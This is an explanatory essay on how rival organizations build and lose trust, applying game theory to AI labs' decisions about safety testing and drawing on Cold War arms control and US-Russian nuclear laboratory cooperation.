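# How trust between rival research organizations is built and lost

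## What does it mean for rivals to trust each other?

One rival trusts another when it believes, strongly enough to act on the belief, that the other will keep to an arrangement even when it could gain by breaking it. Competing firms and hostile states have at times built and lost such trust around dangerous technologies. Suppose two companies are each about to release an AI model that their engineers would rather test for three more months. The managers of each would wait if they were sure the other company would too. But they aren't sure, and a company that waits alone may lose customers to the other. So both companies release their models, though the managers of each would have preferred that both wait.

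OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes a predicament in which companies would prefer to compete with safe products, but many believe they can't because a competitor might beat them to market. OpenAI is one of the frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. A lab's exposure is what it loses if it cooperates and its rival does not, and without some exposure it has nothing to trust its rival with.

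### Liking, prediction and verification

The managers of two rival companies need not like each other to trust each other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, the philosopher Katherine Hawley argued that commitment, rather than goodwill, separates trust from mere reliance. If a colleague always brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities, someone who eats the leftovers every day relies on him but does not trust him, since he never agreed to feed anyone. Similarly, competitors who plan around a lab's consistently late releases rely on the lab without trusting it, because it has promised them nothing.

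Being able to predict what another party will do isn't enough for trust either, and can even work against it. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Staff know how the boss will react to bad news, so they keep it to themselves. The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party in the expectation that it will do something important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party".

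That last clause distinguishes trust from verification, which means checking by inspection, measurement or records that a party does what it promised. If one lab could watch everything its rival did and punish any cheating, it could cooperate without trust. Mayer and colleagues argue more generally that people cooperate without trust whenever outside controls, low stakes or the other side's own motives remove the risk. But checking does not necessarily drive trust out. *Interorganizational Trust* (Zaheer and Harris, 2006), a review of empirical research on trust between firms, includes an early survey by Van de Ven and Walker (1984) that found no support for the claim that monitoring destroys trust.

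### Why a rival might deserve trust

The political theorist Russell Hardin argued in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), as quoted by the archival research project InterPARES Trust, that one party trusts another because the other values the relationship and wants it to continue, and so has selfish reasons to take the first party's interests seriously. Hardin called this "encapsulated interest". For example, a lab that expects to need its competitor's warning about the next security flaw has a reason to honor their last agreement, even if neither company feels any kindness toward the other.

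But this reason lasts only as long as the relationship is worth something. A company whose managers expect to pull far ahead has little use for its rivals' future cooperation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) noted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played only once, which would weaken the players' incentives to cooperate. If they are right, encapsulated interest supports trust least during very rapid progress, when the stakes are highest.

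Mayer and colleagues put the grounds of trust in the trusted party's character and skill as well as in its motives. They named three:

- Ability is the set of skills that lets a party perform in some particular domain. A person may trust an engineer with an analysis and not with a client.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party seems to want to do good to the other, apart from any profit motive.
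- Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. Consistency alone doesn't count, since a party can be consistently selfish.

Competitors find it hard to believe in each other's benevolence, because each gains when the other loses customers. Trust between them therefore depends mostly on integrity and ability, and ability is easy to overlook. A lab's managers could sincerely promise to protect a dangerous model from thieves and still have it stolen. Hardin's account concerns motives, so it barely covers this kind of failure. Mayer and colleagues also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before either side has much evidence of the other's benevolence. They offered this as a hypothesis to test, and they built their model for one individual trusting another. Applying it to whole companies goes beyond that purpose, but is probably still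 useful.

*The practice of trust* presents both accounts as extensions of Diego Gambetta's 1988 definition, under which trusting someone means thinking it probable enough that they will act helpfully, or at least harmlessly, to consider cooperating with them. The accounts differ over where that probability comes from. Game theorists mostly work with the probability itself and set aside its source.

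### Persons, organizations and states

"Lab A trusts Lab B" is shorthand for a claim about the people in Lab A. Zaheer and Harris warn against treating a firm as if it were a person. For them, trust between organizations is the extent to which the members of one share a trusting orientation toward the other, so some members may not share it. Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone (1998) studied 107 relationships between buyers and suppliers of electrical equipment and found that trust between individuals and trust between their firms were "related but distinct", with different effects on negotiation and performance.

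Trust between individuals still matters. Among the studies that Zaheer and Harris review, one found that attachments between the employees who deal with a partner firm make the partnership less likely to end. Another found that trust between executives helps firms form alliances and settle disputes, while trust between middle managers helps more with daily operations. Two chief executives who get on well could therefore sign an agreement that their engineers don't trust. Zaheer and Harris also suggest that equal trust on both sides may be the exception. Most of this evidence comes from buyers, suppliers and alliance partners, who have less to gain from each other's failure than direct competitors do, so it probably makes trust look easier than it is for rivals.

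In *The Dark Matter of World Politics*, Ku and Mitzen (2022) take up the political scientist Brian Rathbun's question of whether one country can trust another or whether only their leaders can trust each other. They observe that if trust rests on leaders' personalities, a change of negotiator changes the outcome. The usual test case is the 1985 Geneva summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes have argued that the trust these two men formed through summits helped to end the Cold War. Ku and Mitzen reply that the handshake mattered because everyone watching took it for granted that two states were meeting too, and that a leader's signature commits the state. They think a mere meeting of minds would have had effects "at most transient and at worst destabilizing". Nobody can test these explanations by rerunning the summit, but the institutional point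 also applies to companies, where a board may not honor a private assurance from one chief executive to another.

### Two games

Whether trust would be enough to get the two labs to wait depends on what each stands to gain. A lab cooperates by delaying its release and defects by going ahead. Game theorists describe such situations with four payoffs: R for each lab if both cooperate, P for each if both defect, and, if only one defects, T for the lab that defects and S for the lab that cooperates. In each cell of the tables, Lab A's payoff comes first.

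In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and to defect otherwise. With R=10, T=7, P=3 and S=0:

| Assurance game | Lab B cooperates | Lab B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A cooperates** | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| **Lab A defects** | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0:

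| Prisoner's dilemma | Lab B cooperates | Lab B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Lab A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that Lab A's managers assign to Lab B cooperating. In the assurance game, cooperating is worth 10*p* to Lab A on average, and defecting is worth 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*). If *p* is 0.9, these are 9 and 6.6, so Lab A should wait. If *p* is 0.3, they are 3 and 4.2, so it should release. With these numbers, waiting is better when *p* is above one half. Only the managers' beliefs need to differ between the two cases, so trust can settle this game.

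In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*). Defecting is worth 1 + *p* more, so no level of trust is high enough to make cooperating the better choice. Trust makes things slightly worse here, because the surer Lab A's managers are that Lab B will hold back, the more they expect to gain by not holding back themselves. Cooperation therefore requires a change in the payoffs. Repeated play can change them, because a lab that cheats today then loses the other's cooperation tomorrow.

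The opening example is an assurance game, since each lab would wait if its managers were sure the other would too. Real managers, however, may not know which payoff table their rival faces. Ku and Mitzen describe the political scientist Andrew Kydd's influential account, in which distrust between states is a lack of exactly this information. Talk does little to supply it, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma has every reason to say what an honest lab would say, that it would wait if others did. This is why researchers are interested in costly signals, which are acts that a trustworthy party is willing to take but an untrustworthy one would usually lose too much by taking.

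### Five factors that favor cooperation between AI developers

Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, gave an early and systematic statement of the problem for AI. In their terms a company cooperates if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and it can do that while competing as hard as it likes on everything else. Cooperating is rational, they assume, when

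*p*R + (1 − *p*)S > *p*T + (1 − *p*)P.

Each of the five terms in that inequality corresponds to a factor that can tip a company toward cooperation. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's plain-language version of the paper.

| Factor | What changes | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | *p* rises | Companies disclose what they invest in safety |
| Shared Upside | R rises | Fraud and risk staff from different firms meet to compare methods |
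| Low Exposure | S rises | EU rules keep electronics with lead solder off the market, so a firm that complies loses little to one that doesn't |
| Low Advantage | T falls | A USB connector that departs from the standard fits few devices |
| Shared Downside | P falls | Nuclear operators set up a private body to evaluate their plants after the Three Mile Island accident |

Only the first factor is trust in the strict sense. The other four alter the payoffs, and a large enough change turns one game into the other. Suppose customers punished any lab that skipped its safety tests alone, so that T, the payoff for defecting alone in the prisoner's dilemma, fell from 5 to 2. Mutual cooperation, at 3, would then be the better outcome for each lab, and they would be in an assurance game, where trust could be enough for them to cooperate. Askell and colleagues add that the assurance game is easier to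 solve, because any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game.

The solder and connector examples are somewhat easier cases than AI safety. A maker of USB plugs doesn't have to trust another maker's integrity, because a company that makes a nonstandard plug hurts its own sales. AI safety has no such built-in penalty. An untested model can be deployed as easily as one that passed its safety tests, so the penalty has to come from customers, courts or regulators. Askell and colleagues thought pressure from all three was weaker for AI than for most industries.

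Trust and payoffs also affect each other. A company that visibly trusts its rival more gives the rival reason to trust it in return, and a visible loss of trust spreads in the same way. Trust is harder in a close race, because a small lead is then worth more to whoever cheats. It is also harder when rivals disagree about risk, because a cautious lab has reason to doubt the restraint of a competitor whose managers see no danger.

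The authors acknowledge that the model leaves several things out. Companies can cooperate by degrees, and they can defect unintentionally by failing to foresee the consequences of investing too little in safety. For AI, the most serious simplification is probably the assumption that each company understands perfectly what the other is doing. No clear line separates enough testing from too little, so a lab could keep its promise and appear to have broken it, or the reverse. The whole analysis also assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which the authors concede may be false.

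### Reading trust from behavior

Researchers cannot observe trust directly because it is a belief. Many ask about it in surveys, and others look for behavior that would be foolish without trust, such as a party dropping its safeguards, volunteering information that could hurt it, or accepting a looser contract.

Dropped safeguards are the best candidate for a sign that rivals trust each other. Ranjay Gulati's 1995 study of alliances, as Zaheer and Harris report it, found that repeat partners and partners from the same country were less likely to use shared equity to protect themselves. But Gulati assumed that repeat partners trusted each other and treated the missing equity as a sign of that trust, so the study can't show that trust was the cause. Zaheer and Venkatraman, who measured trust by survey in a study from the same year, found that it was associated with *more* hierarchical arrangements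 between firms.

Contracts are a less reliable sign of trust. One study in the review linked greater trust to more complex contracts, perhaps because partners who trust each other are willing to write more down. Another found that trust did not make contracts cheaper to draw up, though trustworthiness did lower the costs after signing. Volunteered information is also an ambiguous sign. Several of the surveys treat open exchange as a cause of trust, so a company that shares its data may be trying to earn trust that does not yet exist.

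Keating and Ruzicka (2014), in *Trusting relationships in international politics*, count a relationship between states as trusting when a state removes or declines to adopt hedges, the precautions it would take in case its partner lets it down. They argue that cooperation, warm language and even a calculated acceptance of vulnerability are misleading signs of trust, because by those measures the United States and the Soviet Union would appear to have trusted each other when they did not. They see trust without hedging developing in the alliance between the United States and Japan. Such trust seems to be rare, since Stiles, in *Trust and Hedging in International Relations*, studied Europe's microstates over several centuries and found that most of them hedge, for example by agreeing only to arrangements with opt-out clauses.

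A party may go without a safeguard for reasons other than trust. A very small state, or a start-up that depends on a larger competitor's computers, may be unable to afford one, and Mayer and colleagues point out that a lack of alternatives can produce cooperation without trust. Going without a safeguard is the strongest evidence of trust when the party could easily have kept it and knew what it stood to lose without it.

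## How can repeated dealings and costly gestures create trust?

Rivals who start with little trust in each other can build it through repeated dealings and costly signals. Game theorists have worked out when each should succeed, and laboratory subjects have behaved only roughly as the theory predicts.

### The weight of the next round

Suppose the two labs play the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, with T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, every year with no fixed end. Let *d* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a lab puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. A low *d* can mean that the managers are impatient or that they doubt the game will continue. If they value next year's payoff as much as this year's but see only a 60% chance that the game will continue, *d* is 0.6.

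Suppose each lab follows a rule that game theorists call "grim": cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. A lab that keeps cooperating gets R every year, which is worth

R + *d*R + *d*²R + … = R/(1 − *d*).

A lab that defects now gets T once and P in every later year, which is worth

T + *d*P/(1 − *d*).

Setting the first amount at or above the second, multiplying through by 1 − *d* and collecting terms gives the condition for cooperation to last:

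*d* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the break-even value of *d* is 2/4, or 0.5. Cheating gains a lab 2 this year and loses it 2 in every later year. When *d* is 0.5, all the later years together count as much as this one, so the gain and the loss cancel.

No rule can sustain steady cooperation when *d* is below 0.5. Grim is the harshest punishment available, since a lab can always secure P by defecting. Milder punishments require more patience. Under tit for tat, a lab cooperates in the first round and then copies its rival's last move. A rival could exploit that by defecting every other year, and *d* must be at least two-thirds to make this unprofitable.

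Meeting the condition only makes cooperation possible. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) point out in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* that defecting forever remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. Two patient labs that each expect the other to cheat will both cheat, confirming their expectations. So belief still matters in the repeated game. Suppose Lab A's managers think Lab B either follows the grim rule or always defects. At *d* = 0.75, following the grim rule earns Lab A 12 over the whole game against a grim rival and 3 against a defector, while always defecting earns it 8 and 4. These are the payoffs of an assurance game, and cooperating is better if the managers see more than one chance in five that Lab B is grim. When the future matters less, they need more trust to start cooperating. At *d* = 0.6 they need better than even odds, and at 0.5 they need to be certain.

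### A known last round

Cooperation unravels if both labs know that the game will end after, say, year ten. In year ten neither has any later cooperation to protect, so both defect. In year nine each knows that the other will defect in year ten whatever happens, so neither has a reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to year one. Cooperation can survive if the game merely might end each year, because the labs never know that a round is the last.

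Real players seldom reason back that far, and they may be right not to. The economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that even a small chance of facing a player committed to reciprocating can make it rational for selfish players to cooperate until close to the end. But the managers of a lab that is about to pull ahead permanently may foresee a last round when their rivals don't.

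### Mistakes and misread moves

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with the same payoffs as above. The 14 entries played 200 rounds against each other, against copies of themselves and against a program that moved at random. Tit for tat, the simplest entry, won. Axelrod circulated the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries and no fixed last round, and tit for tat won again. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) he argued that it succeeded because it was "nice", meaning that it never defected first, and because it was quick to retaliate, quick to forgive and easy to understand. It never outscored its partner in a match, but it won overall because both did well.

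Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th, partly because some of the other programs exploited its tolerance of single defections.

Axelrod's programs always made the move they intended and saw the other's move correctly, but companies don't always do either. Suppose two labs are playing tit for tat and Lab A misses a commitment by accident in year three. Lab B retaliates in year four, just as Lab A goes back to cooperating. Lab A then retaliates in year five, and so on. Each lab gets 5 and 0 in alternate years, an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation, until another accident breaks the cycle.

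Fudenberg and colleagues studied how people cooperate when an apparent betrayal may be an accident. They paid 384 volunteers at Harvard to play against anonymous partners by computer. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, for an average of about eight rounds. In the main treatments the computer changed one move in eight to its opposite. It told players when it had changed their own move but not when it had changed their partner's, so they couldn't tell an accident from a betrayal. Cooperating cost a player 2 points, worth about seven cents, and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points depending on the treatment.

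The 3-point treatment shows how mistakes can undermine cooperation. In this treatment, T=3, R=1 and P=0, so without mistakes the condition for cooperation would be *d* ≥ 2/3. The actual *d* was 7/8, but because one move in eight went wrong, always defecting was the only equilibrium. Subjects cooperated 32% of the time, compared with 49% to 61% in the other three treatments, where cooperation could be an equilibrium.

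For the 8-point treatment, the researchers also varied how often mistakes happened:

| | No mistakes | 1 move in 16 | 1 move in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Went back to cooperating after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |

In Fudenberg and colleagues' *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, people gave their partners the benefit of the doubt when mistakes were possible, and many said so in a questionnaire afterward. Occasional mistakes didn't reduce cooperation. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which of 20 rules the subjects were following. In the three treatments with frequent mistakes and larger rewards for cooperating, lenient rules such as tit for two tats accounted for about 60% of subjects, and tit for tat for only 6% to 9%. Cooperative rules also earned more than uncooperative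 ones in those treatments. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one repeat of the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which succeeded.

Leniency has a weakness that Maynard Smith's program had already run into. A player who defects every other round does better against tit for two tats than an honest cooperator does. The researchers found no significant share of subjects trying this, but the subjects were students who took 1.3 seconds over each move, and a company's strategists have more time to think of it. A first defection that costs seven cents is also easy to ignore, while a government that could lose a war through a single betrayal cannot wait for a second one. Leniency is therefore realistic mainly when rivals have limited how much they can lose in each round.

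### Kydd's model of reassurance

In repeated play, a lab may cooperate only because it fears punishment. Kydd reserves "trust" for the belief that the other side would rather reciprocate cooperation than exploit it. In his model, a trustworthy party has the preferences of an assurance game and an untrustworthy party has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Each party knows its own type but can only guess at the other's.

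Let *p* be a trustworthy party's belief that its rival is trustworthy too, and suppose that trustworthy rivals cooperate and untrustworthy ones defect. By the inequality from Askell and colleagues, the trustworthy party should then cooperate when

*p* > (P − S)/((P − S) + (R − T)).

Here P − S is what a lab loses by cooperating with a cheat, and R − T is what it gains by reciprocating instead of exploiting. In the previous section's assurance game both are 3, so the threshold is 0.5. If customers promise to stay for a while with any lab that delays a release for testing, and this raises S from 0 to 2, then P − S falls to 1 and the threshold falls to 0.25.

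Parties can also raise *p* itself. Say Lab A's managers put the chance that Lab B is trustworthy at 0.4, which is too low for them to cooperate when the threshold is 0.5. Lab B then lets outside testers examine its next model before release. If 90% of trustworthy labs would do this and 30% of untrustworthy ones would, Bayes' rule gives a new belief of

(0.4 × 0.9)/(0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36/0.54 ≈ 0.67,

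and Lab A should now cooperate. If Lab B had refused instead, the belief would have dropped to 0.04/0.46, or about 0.09. Once a gesture becomes something that trustworthy labs usually make, not making it is damaging.

A promise that both types make equally often leaves the belief at 0.4, which is why talk alone usually achieves little. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* describes an exception. When businesses under intense competition make costly changes in expectation of cooperation between two countries, leaders who mean to cooperate can show it just by saying so, because the businesses' changes supply the cost that words lack.

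### How big should the gesture be?

The 90% and 30% figures are made up, and much depends on whether rivals can find gestures like that. Kydd argued that they always can, because trustworthy parties are always somewhat more willing to take the risk. Both types lose equally if a rival exploits them, but only the untrustworthy type gives up a gain by not exploiting the rival. Offensive realists, who think that states must assume the worst of each other, reply that real gestures carry either so little risk that a hostile state would make them too or so much that nobody would.

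Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's argument on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. Pairs played two rounds. In the second, a trustworthy player earned $1 from mutual cooperation and $0.67 from exploiting a cooperator, and these amounts were reversed for an untrustworthy player. Mutual defection paid $0.33 and being exploited paid nothing. The first round used the same payoffs multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2, so cooperating in it could be a small or large gesture.

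Suppose, with these payoffs, that each player has a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy. An untrustworthy player then gains by faking cooperation in the first round if the factor is below two-thirds, and a trustworthy player won't dare to cooperate if it is above 2. Between those values, cooperation proves that a player is trustworthy. If the chance is only one in ten, that range narrows to between 0.20 and 0.25. Kydd is right that the range never vanishes, but deeply distrustful governments might still struggle to find it, because they don't know the exact payoffs.

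Yoder and Haynes gave their subjects a payoff table, and the results only partly supported Kydd's theory. As it predicts, pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most in the second round when the first had involved middling stakes. At the lowest stakes, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves, so cooperating revealed little about whether a player was trustworthy. At the highest stakes they made nearly 85%, but few players risked cooperating. However, initial distrust reduced cooperation far more than Kydd expected. When the chance of facing a trustworthy partner was one in three, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even at fairly favorable stakes. This is a serious shortfall, because Yoder and Haynes designed the experiment as an easy test for the theory. But their subjects could make only one gesture and couldn't explain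 it.

### Osgood's GRIT

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed making many gestures and explaining them, a strategy he called GRIT (Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension Reduction). One side publicly declares that it intends to reduce tension, then announces a small step and carries it out on schedule whatever the other side does. The step should be easy for the other side to check and too small to endanger the country taking it. The first side invites some kind of reply but doesn't demand one. If the other side replies, the next step can be bigger. If it takes advantage, the first side responds only in equal measure, then returns to conciliation. If the other side does nothing, the first side keeps going for a while, much as the lenient players in the Harvard experiment did.

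Small steps can also add up to trust in Kydd's terms. Suppose trustworthy rivals take a given step 90% of the time and untrustworthy ones 70% of the time. One step raises a belief of 0.4 that a rival is trustworthy to only 0.46, but a second raises it to 0.52, above the threshold. This assumes that an untrustworthy rival decides afresh each time. A rival that was waiting for the chance to make one large betrayal would take every small step, so the steps would not be evidence that it was trustworthy.

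Svenn Lindskold, a social psychologist who ran several of the laboratory tests and reviewed the research in 1978, reported strong support for the individual parts of GRIT. Announcing cooperative intentions made partners more cooperative, and repeated conciliatory acts made them more trusting. The evidence on measured retaliation is weaker. In one experiment, a programmed opponent answered a subject's penalties with an equal penalty, a penalty of a different size, or none, and then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. Subjects who had met equal retaliation at first cooperated more than those who had met unequal retaliation, but not significantly more than those who had met none. The advantage soon faded, perhaps because the opponent never hit back when subjects exploited its promises. The subjects in these experiments were also playing for points against a programmed opponent, so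 the results support the psychology behind Osgood's advice better than they support the claim that a superpower should follow it.

### Gorbachev's gestures, 1985 to 1988

Mikhail Gorbachev came closer than anyone to trying Osgood's method. In April 1985, a month after taking office as Soviet leader, he froze the deployment of medium-range missiles in Europe. That August he stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Ronald Reagan's administration dismissed the offer as propaganda, noting that the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, but the United States did not reciprocate, and he ended it in February 1987. *Gorbachev and GRIT*, a paper from the research organization RAND, examines whether arms control succeeded because of such unilateral actions or in spite of them. The test moratorium followed Osgood's method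 closely, so its failure is some evidence that arms control succeeded in spite of them.

Later steps required the Soviet Union to give up more. In December 1987 Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which both countries scrapped all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan in May 1988, and that December Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his forces by 500,000 without asking for anything in return.

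Kydd calls the INF Treaty the "first important costly signal" of the period. He argues that an expansionist Soviet leader could easily have paused some tests but would not have given up weapons that threatened Western Europe, and that this is why American officials began to change their minds. Details of the treaty fit this account. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, write that Gorbachev gave up some of the Soviet military's most advanced systems, above all the Oka missile. The Soviet Union gave the Oka's range as 400 kilometers, which would have exempted it from the treaty. Gorbachev also accepted foreign inspectors on Soviet missile sites. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification*, argue that accepting inspection was itself an act of trust because it meant accepting vulnerability. If so, trust had begun to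 grow before the treaty was signed.

Some of that earlier trust may have come from domestic policy. In December 1986 Gorbachev released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. George Shultz, then US secretary of state, later wrote that this "made an impact on some of Gorbachev's most severe skeptics". Freeing a dissident gave the United States almost nothing to exploit, but a hard-liner would have hated to do it. Gestures like this avoid the problem of finding the right size, because a government can make a large one without exposing itself to its rival. They carry risks at home, which may be part of why rivals believe them. *Getting Your Message Across*, a study of nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, proposes that American policymakers believed a signal when Soviet leaders had made themselves politically vulnerable by sending it. Leaders can't shift the loss of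 their own jobs onto the population, as they can with harm to the state.

The rival explanation is that the Soviet Union was running out of money. Snyder (1988), writing at the time, observed that Gorbachev's plan for growth required cheaper military and Third World policies and stable relations with the West. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complained that scholars had produced dozens of complex models of the influence of ideas but only a few bare accounts of the material pressures on Moscow.

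If economic decline would have pushed even an expansionist leader into the same cuts, the cuts were weak evidence of Gorbachev's intentions. Suppose decline raised the share of untrustworthy leaders who would make the gesture from 30% to 80%. By Kydd's own arithmetic, an observer who put the probability that Gorbachev was trustworthy at 0.4 would raise it only to 0.43 after the cuts. In that case, American officials who came to trust Gorbachev because of the cuts would have been right by luck. Kydd did not offer the history as a strict test of his theory, and it could hardly be one, since his models allow almost any behavior under some set of beliefs.

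Economic need probably explains why Moscow wanted to end the arms race, but it explains the timing less well. Snyder traces the first changes in Soviet policy to the mid-1970s, when procurement of strategic weapons leveled off, a decade before relations improved. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, compared relations before and after Gorbachev took power. They credited most of the improvement to his accession and gave more qualified credit to his unilateral initiatives. Suri, in *Explaining the End of the Cold War*, argues that a persuasive account must include both the leaders and the economic and social forces around them.

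The economic account is weakest on the gestures that saved little or no money. The Soviet Union had already built the Oka missiles and gained almost nothing financially by freeing Sakharov. A leader who wanted only to cut costs could have kept the missiles and left Sakharov in exile. These gestures therefore gave American officials better reason to revise their view of Soviet intentions than the troop cuts did, since an expansionist leader who had run out of money might also have cut troops.

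## Do exchanges of scientists and staff build trust between their organisations?

In 1988, a few months after signing the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union and the United States let each other's nuclear weapons scientists onto their test sites. Scientists from the same laboratories kept working together, with interruptions, until 2014. Their collaboration is probably the best evidence on whether trust between individuals can lead their institutions to trust each other.

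In theory, exchanges build trust in steps. People who solve a technical problem together find out whether the others are competent and honest. They also learn how the other organization works and who there can change things. They can then raise an awkward question privately, before anyone senior has taken a position on it. Finally, they go home and argue for cooperation with their own managers or ministers. Any of these steps can fail. Hosts may show visitors only what they want them to see, superiors may reject an understanding their staff reached privately, and a government may remain distrustful even when its scientists trust their foreign colleagues completely.

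### Two explosions in 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the size of underground nuclear tests, but by 1987 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had ratified it, because they disagreed about how to check compliance. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, both governments sent weapons specialists to Geneva to help the diplomats, and the two sides agreed on a trial in which each country would set off one explosion while scientists from both measured it. The Americans held theirs in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the Soviets held theirs on September 14 at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. According to a White House statement from that day (Reagan Library, 1988), the Americans wanted the Soviet Union to accept routine use of CORRTEX, the measuring method the United States preferred.

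The governments signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. But Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada and later became Russia's minister of atomic energy, thought the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". Hecker (2017), who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory at the time, agreed. At earlier conferences, Soviet weapons scientists had hidden where they worked by claiming to be from the Academy of Sciences. Over months at the test sites, the Americans worked out which laboratories the Soviet scientists really came from and became curious to see them.

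One Soviet participant remembered an American saying that he could no longer imagine how the two countries could start a war. The remark shows that the visitors' feelings had changed, but none of them had any say over whether there would be a war.

### The directors' visits

In 1990 Mikhailov invited visiting American scientists to Sarov, a secret weapons city that the Soviet government had removed from maps. Hecker asked Washington for approval to explore joint research but got little response until the second half of 1991. By then the Soviet Union was breaking up, and President George H. W. Bush feared that its weapons scientists would spread their knowledge abroad. The directors of the two Russian laboratories visited Livermore and Los Alamos on February 10–14, 1992, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, and the American directors went to Russia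 later that month.

In Russia the directors drew up a list of problems to work on together, including warhead safety and nuclear terrorism. Hecker heard that National Security Council staff declared the document did not exist and threw it in the wastepaper basket. The US energy secretary approved joint work, but only in basic science. The first contract, in October 1992, covered experiments with pulsed power and very strong magnetic fields.

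### Guarding the uranium

Theft was the more urgent problem. At the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, a broken-down chain-link fence and an unarmed night watchman protected a building full of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs. In *Striking a Balance* (2005), Talmadge compares an attempt by government negotiators to secure such material with one by the laboratories.

The negotiators started in early 1992 and managed about one significant exchange every few months. In September 1993 they agreed to improve security on a single production line, which handled low-enriched uranium that posed almost no risk. Russian officials repeatedly refused to extend the work to weapons-usable material.

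In April 1994 a newly appointed undersecretary of energy, Charles Curtis, told the American laboratories to try. The Russian scientists got their ministry's approval by telephone over a weekend, and within six weeks Hecker was in Sarov signing contracts. One American remembered the Russian director pausing, pen in hand, before he signed the first contracts, as if thinking, "I'm taking a hell of a risk here." By the end of the year the scientists had largely finished a model security system at the Moscow building, and the laboratories had spent less than $2 million.

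Personal trust only partly explains this speed. The scientists planned everything jointly, used equipment from both countries, and brought Russia's security service, the FSB, into early discussions to make it less likely to block the work later. They also divided the lobbying, which Hecker summed up as "you work your government, we'll work our government". Mikhailov, by then minister, moved the demonstration equipment to his own office and showed it to hundreds of officials.

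This way of working depended on privacy. In 1995 senior officials of both countries decided to write a report on nuclear security for their presidents. The US State and Defense Departments insisted on including the laboratories' tentative plan for four warhead assembly plants, though the Russian scientists had not yet persuaded their own government to accept it. Russian officials immediately struck it out, and the scientists needed until the winter of 1997–98 to recover the lost progress.

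Talmadge rates the sites where each program began work between 1994 and 1997 by the type and amount of nuclear material they held:

| Program | High importance | Moderate | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory to laboratory | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Government to government | 1 | 7 | 9 | 17 |

The table somewhat overstates the scientists' advantage, because their program concentrated on defense sites and the governments' program on civilian ones. The first two years are better evidence for Talmadge's argument, since the negotiators asked for access to weapons-usable uranium and didn't get it.

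### When the advocates left

Several of the scientists' supporters left the US government around the start of 1997, and officials at the Department of Energy took control of the program. They did so because the laboratories had chosen sites almost at random, and scientists sometimes put tasks that would build trust ahead of those that would secure material soonest. The budget had also grown to more than $100 million a year, and officials feared that one bad audit could end the program.

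In 1998 the department issued standards for every site without consulting anyone in Russia, then froze or canceled existing projects that didn't meet them. The Russians who had argued for those projects at home lost the most, because their American partners had made them look unreliable. That year Mikhailov resigned and Vladimir Putin became head of the FSB, whose former officers began to take senior posts in the atomic ministry.

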